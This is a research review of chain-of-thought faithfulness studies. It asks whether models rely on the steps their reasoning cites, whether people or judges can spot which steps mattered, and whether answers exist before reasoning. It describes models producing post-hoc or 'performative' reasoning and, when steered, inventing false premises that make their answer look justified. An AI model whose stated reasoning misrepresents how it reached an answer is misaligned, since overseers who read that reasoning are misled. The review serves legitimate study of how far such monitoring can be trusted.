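Liu and colleagues tested whether their measure detects hidden influences by giving the model extra information and telling it not to mention that information. In one version, the prompt included the model's earlier answer and a claim that an expert had endorsed it. Unfaithfulness rose at the answer on all three tests, but not over the whole chain. In another version, the prompt included an outline of the earlier solution. This raised unfaithfulness over the whole chain, though only by about one percentage point on the mathematics tests.

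In a third version, the researchers told the model that an expert had rejected the earlier answer, then looked at the cases where the model changed it. Qwen3-30B's scores at the answer rose, but the increases on the mathematics tests were within the margin of error. The effect was much clearer for Ministral-3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 14.8% to 32.6%.

The circle problem shows why a reader might miss such an influence. When the prompt included the endorsed answer, Qwen3-30B wrote nearly the same valid solution and DeepSeek drew the same links between the solution's steps, but unfaithfulness rose from 4.7% to 17.2%.

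The scores moved in the expected direction, but they may not detect the hint itself. D1 measures dependence on other steps, and the hint is in the prompt. If the hint stays in the prompt when the researchers remove the steps, the model can predict the answer without them. D2 then shrinks, and the ratio can rise even if D1 stays the same. Reporting D1 and D2 separately for each kind of hint would settle this.

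### Training for faithfulness

Models do not seem to favour faithful orderings of their own reasoning steps. Liu and colleagues rearranged the steps of finished solutions in different ways, keeping each step after the steps it cites. The model's original order usually ranked near the middle of these alternatives for unfaithfulness.

They then tried to train models to be more faithful. In ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model solves practice problems and trains on the solutions that reach the right answer. The faithfulness version also rewards the model, with a small weight α, for predicting each step from its cited steps alone. It maximises the average of

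(1 − α) log p(solution | all earlier steps) + α log p(solution | cited steps only)

In the main experiments, α was between 0.0005 and 0.005. The table shows unfaithfulness over the whole chain.

| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Faithfulness fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 17.3% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Omni-MATH-2 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.9% | 27.6% | 27.5% |
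| Qwen3-30B | MATH | 19.3% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.4% | 22.0% | 21.7% |

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning are all under half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of each score. On MATH, Qwen3-4B also ended up less faithful than before any training. Removing the steps that don't lead to the answer from the training solutions helped more. It lowered the model's score to 18.3%, where lower means more faithful, but this is still above the score before training. None of these methods noticeably reduced accuracy, so there is little sign that the models needed their uncited dependencies to answer correctly.

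### Why the results seem to conflict

Lee and colleagues found that masking identifies the stated links no better than distance between steps does, whereas Liu and colleagues found that most dependence goes through the stated links. Both results could be true, and distance may be the main reason. In the circle problem, every cited step is the one just before, so a model that always relied on the nearest step, whatever the text implied, would get a low unfaithfulness score. Liu and colleagues do not report the score for a graph that links each step to the previous one, which is essentially the baseline that masking failed to beat in Lee and colleagues' study.

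The chains also differ greatly in length. QwQ-32B's solutions to AIME problems averaged 456 steps, or about 104,000 pairs of steps, and fewer than 1% of those pairs have an arrow. A five-step solution has only ten pairs. Finding the right links is much harder in long solutions, which also give the model more opportunities to use something the text doesn't cite. But length can't be the whole explanation, since masking did no better on Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a reasoning model.

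Masking and removal also treat repetition differently. Reasoning models often restate their results, so masking one mention of the radius may give a low score even if the model uses the radius. Liu and colleagues remove all the uncited steps at once, so a repeated result cannot hide their combined influence.

Both methods are also sensitive to wording, because KL divergence rises whenever the probabilities change, even if the model only becomes more likely to write "hence" than "thus". Neighbouring sentences probably influence notation and phrasing strongly, which would raise the masking scores of nearby steps and would also raise D1 if those steps are not cited.

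The two groups also count different links. Liu and colleagues include only the steps needed to derive a result. Lee and colleagues also include links from a plan to its execution and from a statement to a doubt about it. Masking might do better on the "infer" links alone.

Language models drew the graphs in both studies. Liu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash redraw their MATH graphs, and the links agreed closely, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95. Random mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain their result, although the models could share a way of reading that people don't. In Lee and colleagues' study, Gemini's arrows matched human arrows less closely, which would make any real correspondence harder to find.

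A model's internal states may contain information about the links that masking doesn't reveal. Lee and colleagues cite work by Tianjun Zhong, Linyang He and Nima Mesgarani (2026), who trained a classifier to recover the premises of each step from a model's internal states. Their study used artificial logic problems, and a model can represent a link without using it.

The evidence that models use the text just before a step is stronger than the evidence that they use the particular reason the text gives. A better test would compare pairs of steps that are equally far apart, some linked in the text and some not. If hiding the earlier step affected the later one more in the linked pairs, distance could not explain the difference.

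### Numbers and the words around them

In mathematics, a program can draw some of the links without interpreting the prose. In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 write solutions to 1,671 problems and extracted every mathematical expression from the solutions. Their program links two expressions if they are the same or share a part, so it links "4" to a later "4 + 5". It works backwards from the answer until it reaches numbers in the question.

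They then gave 15 open models (1 to 70 billion parameters) these solutions with all the linked expressions masked. Every model became less certain of the answer on every test. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.002 to 1.02 for Qwen3-32B. It also rose when they masked only the expressions along a single path from question to answer.

These results show that the models use the numbers in a solution, but they are weaker evidence about which specific links the models use. Because the program links any two matching expressions, its graphs for AIME problems average 567 links among 51 expressions, or about 11 per expression. The steps that Lee and colleagues annotated have one or two links each, so many of the program's links are probably coincidences. The models in this experiment were also given o3's reasoning rather than their own.

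Saha and colleagues tried to show that models also represent the links internally. They compared the probability a model assigns to the expressions along a path in the graph with the probability it assigns to the same number of random tokens from outside the graph. The path often had a higher probability than every random set. But tokens outside the graph are mostly words, and Wang, Yu and colleagues found that models tend to be more certain about parts of formulas than about words like "thus" and "since". A set of unlinked numbers might therefore have scored as high as the path.

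One of their experiments concerns the words around the mathematics, including the connectives. They masked either the linked expressions or everything else in the solution, and counted how often the first token of the answer changed. The table gives averages over the 15 models.

| Test | Expressions masked | Everything else masked |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 10% |
| MATH500 | 38% | 29% |
| AIME | 32% | 30% |

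On school arithmetic, the numbers were nearly enough by themselves. On harder problems, losing the words did almost as much damage as losing the numbers. Saha and colleagues suggest that a model can guess how the numbers are related in simple solutions because these all follow much the same pattern, but needs connectives and other words to work out the relations in complex ones.

This would fit with connectives helping a model use earlier steps, but the masked words also include nouns, conditions and whole statements in prose. An experimenter would have to mask only the connectives to learn what they contribute.

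### Links with and without a connective

None of these four studies compares links marked by a connective with links that readers have to infer. Bogdan and colleagues score pairs of sentences regardless of their wording. Liu and colleagues score links between whole steps of several sentences each, so many connectives fall inside a step.

Lee and colleagues define their links by content, not by connectives, and their "infer" label covers causes, explanations and conditions. Their method keeps a sentence whole if the premise comes after the conclusion, as in "Cigarettes should not be banned, since…". The reason and the claim then belong to the same step, so no link can join them. The masking test therefore covers many uses of "so" and "therefore" but few of "because".

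Their published annotations would let an experimenter divide the "infer" links into those where the later step begins with "so" or "therefore" and those where it doesn't, and then compare the masking scores. The report hypothesis predicts higher scores for links marked with these words, while the habit hypothesis predicts little difference between links of the same length. Without matching for length, "so" could appear to mark stronger dependence just because it usually joins neighbouring steps.

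## Can readers tell which earlier steps the model used?

Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on which earlier steps each step follows from. A reader who wants to know how a model reached its answer also needs to know which earlier steps in the chain of thought affected what the model wrote. Researchers have tested whether people can tell this from the text, and whether language models do any better.

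### Deleting one sentence

Levy and colleagues ran the test with people. They used reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. To apply their definition of dependence, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write a later one (the target) again. The model always picked its most likely token, so any difference came from the deletion. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new targets were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and set aside the cases in between.

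The researchers turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed the problem and the reasoning up to the target, with four sentences marked. Only one of the four had changed the target when deleted. They picked the other three at random from sentences that had made no difference. As a hint, participants also saw how the target began after the deletion.

The 80 participants all had degrees and spoke English as their first language. They scored 29.3% on average, while guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Neither people with a scientific or technical background nor people who took longer over a question did better than others. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

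Pooling the votes helped somewhat, since the most popular answer was right on 40% of the questions. Strong agreement between readers was no sign that they were right. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right on 10, which is also 40%. (The paper's abstract gives 42% for these questions, but that would be 10.5 questions.)

### Four of the questions

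The table shows four questions on which at least half of the participants agreed. The majority was right about the first two, which come from a problem about a dance class, and wrong about the other two.

| Target | Most popular answer | Sentence that mattered | Start of the new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25…" |
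| "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | "That leaves 20 - 4 = 16 students remaining." | The same | "Wait, remaining after contemporary? Yes, because first…" |
| "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | "So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has…" |
| "Wait, is that right?" | "So, 60% of $5 is 0.6 * 5 = $3." | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be…" |

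In the last question, a remark 17 sentences earlier, with no arithmetic in it, affected what the model wrote next. When the researchers deleted the remark, the model wrote "Therefore" and moved on to the total cost. A reader of the original reasoning would naturally suppose that the model had stopped to check a calculation.

A target can change without stating a different fact. In the problem about a runner's sprints, the original target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The new one began "So first, maybe I should find", which suggests that the model had moved from listing the facts to planning the calculation.

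### What the low score means

A reader can correctly identify what a target follows from and still choose a sentence that made no difference when deleted. If the same fact is in the problem, the model may not need the restatement. This is a particular risk with school arithmetic, where the models solved every problem in the test and many of the facts a reader might choose also appear in the question.

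The test also excludes the sentence just before the target from the possible answers. In the sheep problem, that sentence repeats that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Most participants chose an earlier copy of this fact. Deleting that copy left the later one in place, so their answer counted as wrong even though they were right that the target needs the fact.

Some of the changes are minor. The similarity threshold rules out simple rewording, but the model that rated similarity had to consider a sentence's role in the solution as well as its meaning. The target can therefore count as changed if a deletion leads the model to do the same things in a different order. In the first dance-class question, the model still worked out a quarter of 16, but it multiplied by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4. And since the model always took its most likely token, a deletion could change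 which of two almost equally likely continuations it wrote. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model write 100 continuations.

The score is therefore a poor measure of whether people understand an argument, and it doesn't show that the model's "so" is usually false. In the sheep problem, the sentence beginning "So if Seattle is 20" did depend on the statement that Seattle has 20 sheep.

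The score does show that people can't tell from reading which sentence to remove to change what a model writes next, even with a hint. If participants tended to choose facts, and the problem made those facts unnecessary, that could also explain why they did worse than guessing on Qwen's text. But the test had only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual questions could account for much of the gap between the two models.

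### Harder problems and model judges

Later experiments used harder mathematics, where a model is less able to recover a deleted step from the question. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) kept only problems that a model got wrong at least four times out of five without reasoning. They then deleted steps from its correct solutions one at a time, as long as the model could still reach the right answer from the rest. They called the steps they could not delete "important".

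Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the solutions and labeled each step important or removable. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a related test, it ranked the steps by importance, and the researchers tried deleting the lowest-ranked steps first. This left more steps than trying deletions in random order, for all five models and both sets of problems.

Small classifiers trained on the activations of the model that wrote the solution did much better, with an accuracy of 80% or more. The comparison may have favoured them, because the researchers used the model's own gradients (a measure of how sensitive its output is to each part of the text) to decide which steps were important. They conclude that activations contain information that the tokens do not. But a model computes its activations from the text, so anyone with a copy of the model could recover them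 by running it on the finished solution. The text therefore does contain the information, but Gemini could not extract it by reading.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed the chance of the model's final answer. They call this the step's advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

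Du and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 continuations. In one geometry solution, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup," which had no effect. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%, because the error was in that assignment. Du and colleagues say that the two sentences look equally important. A reader might notice that the second is more specific, but could not tell from that sentence alone that it was correct.

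About 2% of the steps in a small Qwen model's solutions clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Models that judged the steps without special training found few of them. Du and colleagues then trained other models to judge steps and looked at the 0.5% these rated as most important. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55–60% of those top-rated steps had changed the probability by more than 10 points, close to the maximum of 61–62% that noise in the estimates allowed. In solutions with a right answer, only 8–16% had, out of a possible 72% or so.

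This difference may arise partly because models often settled on a wrong answer only in the sentence that stated it, and such sentences are easy to spot.

Advantage also differs from the kind of dependence that "therefore" suggests. If a model solving the apple problem reaches 9 from every point in its solution, every step has an advantage of zero, including the subtraction that gives the 3. A judge could correctly see that the answer depends on the subtraction and still fail this test. But unlike the deletion test with people, this test counts a change in the order of the steps as important only if the final answer changes too.

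In long chains, readers may also lose track of the argument. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that participants had trouble connecting premises to conclusions where the model corrected itself, branched off or revised earlier steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even faithful reasoning text can make an error hard to find. Levy and colleagues used only the first 20 or so sentences of each text, so length is unlikely to explain their participants' low scores.

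### Reasoning text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how reasoning text can help a model without showing readers how the model works. The paper compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The words on the board have to contain whatever the person will need next, but they don't have to record the thinking in between, and they may mean something different to an onlooker than to the writer.

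A model is in a similar position each time it adds a token. The text is its state, meaning the information that one round of computation passes to the next. Models usually keep their earlier activations to save time, but they could recompute them from the text.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so 42 is

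1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1

A program that writes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 one number at a time needs the first five to compute the sixth. But a reader can't tell from those five how the program got 42. A different program could compute two numbers in each round and write only the second, giving 1, 5, 42. Another could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well. The written list can therefore leave out parts of the computation, and the program can use the numbers differently from how a reader would interpret them.

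Words like "so" and "because" indicate where a result came from, which a plain list of numbers doesn't. In "Only 3 remained, because the cooks used 20", the 3 may be a stored result that the model needs later, even if the model didn't get it the way the "because" clause describes. Remarks such as "Okay, let's see" contain no premises, but they may also be part of the state, since they can affect what kind of sentence the model writes next.

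The Catalan programs show only that a model could use words in an unusual way. For the apple problem, an experimenter could change the written 3 to 8 and nothing else. If the model then writes 8 + 6 = 14, it is reading the 8 as an ordinary number. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training on human text may lead models to use words with their normal meanings.

They also say outright that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, which goes further than the evidence. Liu and colleagues found that, at least in short solutions, most of what earlier steps contributed came from the steps the text relied on. Reasoning text can be both state and a partly faithful explanation.

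### Judging whether a step follows

Readers don't need to know anything about the model to check whether each step follows from the ones before it, though this is a different question from whether the model used those earlier steps. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well language models can check whether steps follow. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and had a model rewrite one step in each so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. For example, the rewrite could subtract a term that the original added.

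Three models then judged the solutions in two tests. In the first, they saw the solution only up to a particular step and said whether that step followed. In the second, they read the whole solution and had to find the altered step. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests with unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Altered step found in whole solution | Correct solutions flagged |
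|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges were good at checking a single step but much worse at finding the faulty step in a whole solution. They also reported errors in about half of the correct solutions. The faulty steps that o4-mini accepted in the first test tended to have fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught, so errors in prose were probably harder to spot. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

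The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. Their average ratings ranged from 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see the full solution and which steps were missing. The judges may have filled in the gaps themselves, much as people infer a causal link when a writer leaves out "because".

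Mittal and Arike call the first property "causal faithfulness", but their test measures validity, not what the model used to write the solution. A judge with a perfect score would still approve a flawless apple solution from a model that had remembered the 9.

### Predicting the model's next answer

An accurate stated reason should help readers predict what the model will do in a similar case. This resembles the dispositional account of basing, on which a belief is based on a reason if losing the reason would tend to change the belief. Readers can make such predictions without identifying which sentences the model used.

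Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Participants saw the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 questions in each condition, a two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have made people much more confident but not much more accurate, though some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions again.

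An explanation helped participants predict the model's answer to a new question when it stated a rule that also covered that question. Other explanations drew attention to the wrong detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

Language-model judges making the same kind of predictions gained much more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These figures may exaggerate the benefit, since on one type of question the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations. That is worse than guessing, probably because judges could decline to answer. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than chains of thought did, so an explanation can help predict a model's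 other answers even if it didn't contribute to the original one.

A larger study gives better evidence that self-explanations contain real information about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one type of question, for instance, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease, then judged another patient who differed in one or two respects. Five other models predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

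gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the results were similar for chains of thought.

An explanation might help the predictor only by improving its understanding of heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with those of other models that gave the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that they contained information specific to how that model decides.

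These gains are clearer than the gain for Hong and Roth's participants, perhaps partly because the cases here match closely, while Hong and Roth's questions often required general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues warn that comparing distant cases can test the wrong thing. For example, a model may give the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier, but that explanation doesn't reveal how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

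For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made wrong predictions. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so its choice killed the men both times. A reader who saw only the first answer would have found the stated principle reasonable and predicted the second answer wrongly.

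## Does the answer depend on the reasoning before "therefore"?

A chain of thought usually ends with a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 9", which implies that the steps above it produced the answer. Researchers test this claim by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes. They can do this without knowing how the individual steps are linked.

### Four ways to alter the reasoning

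In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues describe four such tests, which they ran on a 175-billion-parameter chat model using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows each test applied to the apple problem.

| Test | Change to the chain | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after "Only 3 remained" and ask for the answer | If the answer is still 9, the model may not need the later steps |
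| Added mistake | Change it to "Only 8 remained" and let the model write the rest | If the answer is still 9, the model may be ignoring that step |
| Paraphrase | Reword the sentence and let the model write the rest | If accuracy falls, the exact wording was carrying information |
| Filler | Replace the whole chain with dots | If accuracy stays high, the extra computation helps, not the content |

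Every extra token gives a transformer more computation, so the filler test checks whether a model benefits from writing a chain even if it ignores the content. Filler dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight question sets, and paraphrasing the chains hardly changed it. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to have come from what the chains stated.

For truncation and added mistakes, Lanham and colleagues combined the results from every point in the chain into a single score. The score is 0 if the answer never changes, and higher the more the answer depends on the reasoning.

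| Questions | Truncation score | Added-mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
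| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three school science sets. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on reasoning that barely helps it.

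In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and wrote "The correct answer is therefore choice C, 4.67%." The answer depended on the altered step, even though "therefore" connected 6% to 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often reasoning changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, it did so more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums, probably because more capable models can more often answer without writing anything down. If a model gets the same right answer with and without reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning,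 but it may still have used it.

### Early answers in newer models

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They cut each chain at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: asking the model to answer immediately, training a probe (a small classifier) to read the answer from the model's activations, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge from the text whether the chain had settled on an answer.

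On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the immediate answers were accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and Gemini gained accuracy as the chain went on. A value near 0 means they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions, answers were detectable earlier in the activations than in the text.

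Boppana and colleagues call the extra text "performative". In their tests, stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Model size also mattered. On MMLU, the probe could read the answer early in the largest DeepSeek model, but its accuracy started near chance in a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

Part of the gap between probe and text may arise because the probe always had to choose an answer, while Gemini could reply that the text had not yet settled on one. "Performative" may also be too strong for some of this text, since a model could be checking an answer it already favours. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared in the text almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted substantially, which suggests that they often accompany real changes.

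Models can have an answer before they reason in forecasting as well as in exams. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that models asked to forecast events without reasoning gave their usual answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning mostly made them favour that answer more strongly, and it improved accuracy slightly.

### Reading the answer before the chain begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for post-hoc reasoning by looking for answers that were already present before the chain began, in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the colon. They then computed

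w = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no"

The probe measures how closely the activations for a new question point in the direction w. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a question the model will answer "yes" above one the model will answer "no", so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
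|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. On anachronisms, the model was wrong about one time in eight, so a probe that detected only the correct answer could not have scored 0.999. The probe must have detected the answer the model was going to give, even when that answer was wrong.

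Cox and colleagues also altered the reasoning on questions that the models had answered correctly. Replacing it with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with an argument for the wrong answer changed more than half of answers on the anachronisms task, for every model. A model can therefore have an answer before it starts reasoning, need no reasoning to give it, and still follow a bad argument that someone inserts. So changed answers in an added-mistake test can exaggerate how much the model normally relies on its own reasoning.

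### Steering the answer

A probe can find an answer in the activations even if the model never uses it. To test whether it does, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". These pushes flipped more answers than pushes of the same size in random directions, and the difference was greatest in the two largest models.

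The model's reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In an example about Lionel Messi, the model originally gave a true premise and the right answer. After it was pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player, which made the sentence seem plausible. The "therefore" is still valid, so a reader would have to check the facts to notice anything wrong. In other cases, the model still stated true premises but gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

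The push may instead have altered the model's stored information about Messi, so that the model then reasoned faithfully from a false belief. This is difficult to rule out, but to make a sentence plausible, the invented premise has to match the athlete to the particular sport in the question, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to do. The push also continued throughout the reasoning and the answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the model's state before the reasoning began. In the researchers' tests, steering a reasoning model rarely changed its answers.

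### Two routes from question to answer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe the possibilities with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first changes the second. They tested for an arrow from reasoning to answer by giving the model correct reasoning or putting errors into its own. They tested for an arrow from prompt to answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and either rewording the instructions or adding "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They did not change the question, because that would change the right answer.

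| Diagram | Changing the reasoning changes the answer | Changing the instructions changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: prompt → reasoning → answer | Yes | No |
| Common cause: reasoning ← prompt → answer | No | Yes |
| Full connection: both routes to the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation: neither route | No | No |

The final "therefore" is accurate in the chain diagram, where the prompt leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. It is inaccurate under a common cause, where the prompt leads separately to the answer and to an explanation of it. Lehrer's lawyer is a similar case, because he had an argument for his conclusion but believed it because of the tarot cards.

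GPT-3.5's answers depended on its reasoning in one task and mainly on the instructions in another. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, putting random numbers in the reasoning cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, but suggesting a wrong answer in the instructions made no difference. On sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, random numbers lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while the suggestion lowered it to 22.8%. When the model's reasoning about a sum was faulty, its answer was still correct more than 60% of the time. Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks, giving 24 pairs. The answer depended only on the reasoning in 4 pairs (a chain), only on the instructions in 5 (a common cause), on both in 10 (full connection) and on neither in 5 (isolation).

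They then compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see how later training affects these links. The table gives the average change in accuracy.

| Version | Effect of changing the reasoning | Effect of changing the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 20.4 points | 11.1 points |
| After instruction tuning | 17.9 points | 15.6 points |
| After further training on human preferences | 13.8 points | 6.6 points |

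Instruction tuning made the answers depend less on the reasoning and more on irrelevant features of the prompt. Preference training reduced both kinds of dependence. The model's accuracy was also lower after each stage, so it had less room to fall. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, adjusted for this and found the same decline in the effect of the reasoning. Unlike instruction tuning, putting two worked examples in the prompt made GPT-3.5's answers depend more on the reasoning and less on the instructions.

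The follow-up also tested five reasoning models on six tasks each. They fitted the chain diagram in 19 of the 30 cases, compared with 9 of 30 for ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fitted it on five tasks each. The three models distilled from R1 fitted it on three tasks each, no better than an ordinary Qwen model. Rewarding correct answers may therefore teach a model to use its reasoning, while training it to copy another model's reasoning may not.

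The labels depend on whether an effect is statistically detectable, regardless of its size. Errors in the reasoning cut R1's accuracy on addition from 99.6% to 27.8%, but this case isn't labelled a chain because suggesting a wrong answer also lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. LogiQA is labelled a chain even though errors lowered accuracy by only 6.7 points. GPT-4 on GSM8K is labelled a chain in the first paper and an isolation in the second, which used fewer kinds of alteration.

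The R1 results also concern the short explanation that R1 gives after its long private reasoning. When Fu and colleagues altered the private reasoning, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. But they kept the explanation fixed, so the model could still read the result there. The private reasoning may have shaped that explanation originally.

### "Decorative" steps

A chain of thought can determine the answer even if many of its steps contribute nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues, in a post on the forum LessWrong, call such steps decorative. They argue that earlier tests mislabel some useful steps as decorative because a step can support the answer in two ways. It may be necessary along with the other steps, or sufficient without them, as when the model checks a result it already has. Altering only the check doesn't change the answer, because the original result is still there.

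Their score therefore averages two measurements:

score = ½ × (effect of altering the step when earlier steps are intact + effect when earlier steps are altered too)

Each effect is the absolute change in the probability of the model's answer. Suppose a model solving the apple problem writes "Only 3 remained" and then "Check: 23 − 20 = 3". Altering the check might lower the probability of "9" only from 0.98 to 0.97. But if the earlier step has 8 instead of 3, the correct check might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.70. The score is the average of the two changes, ½ × (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305. With only the first measurement, the check would look decorative.

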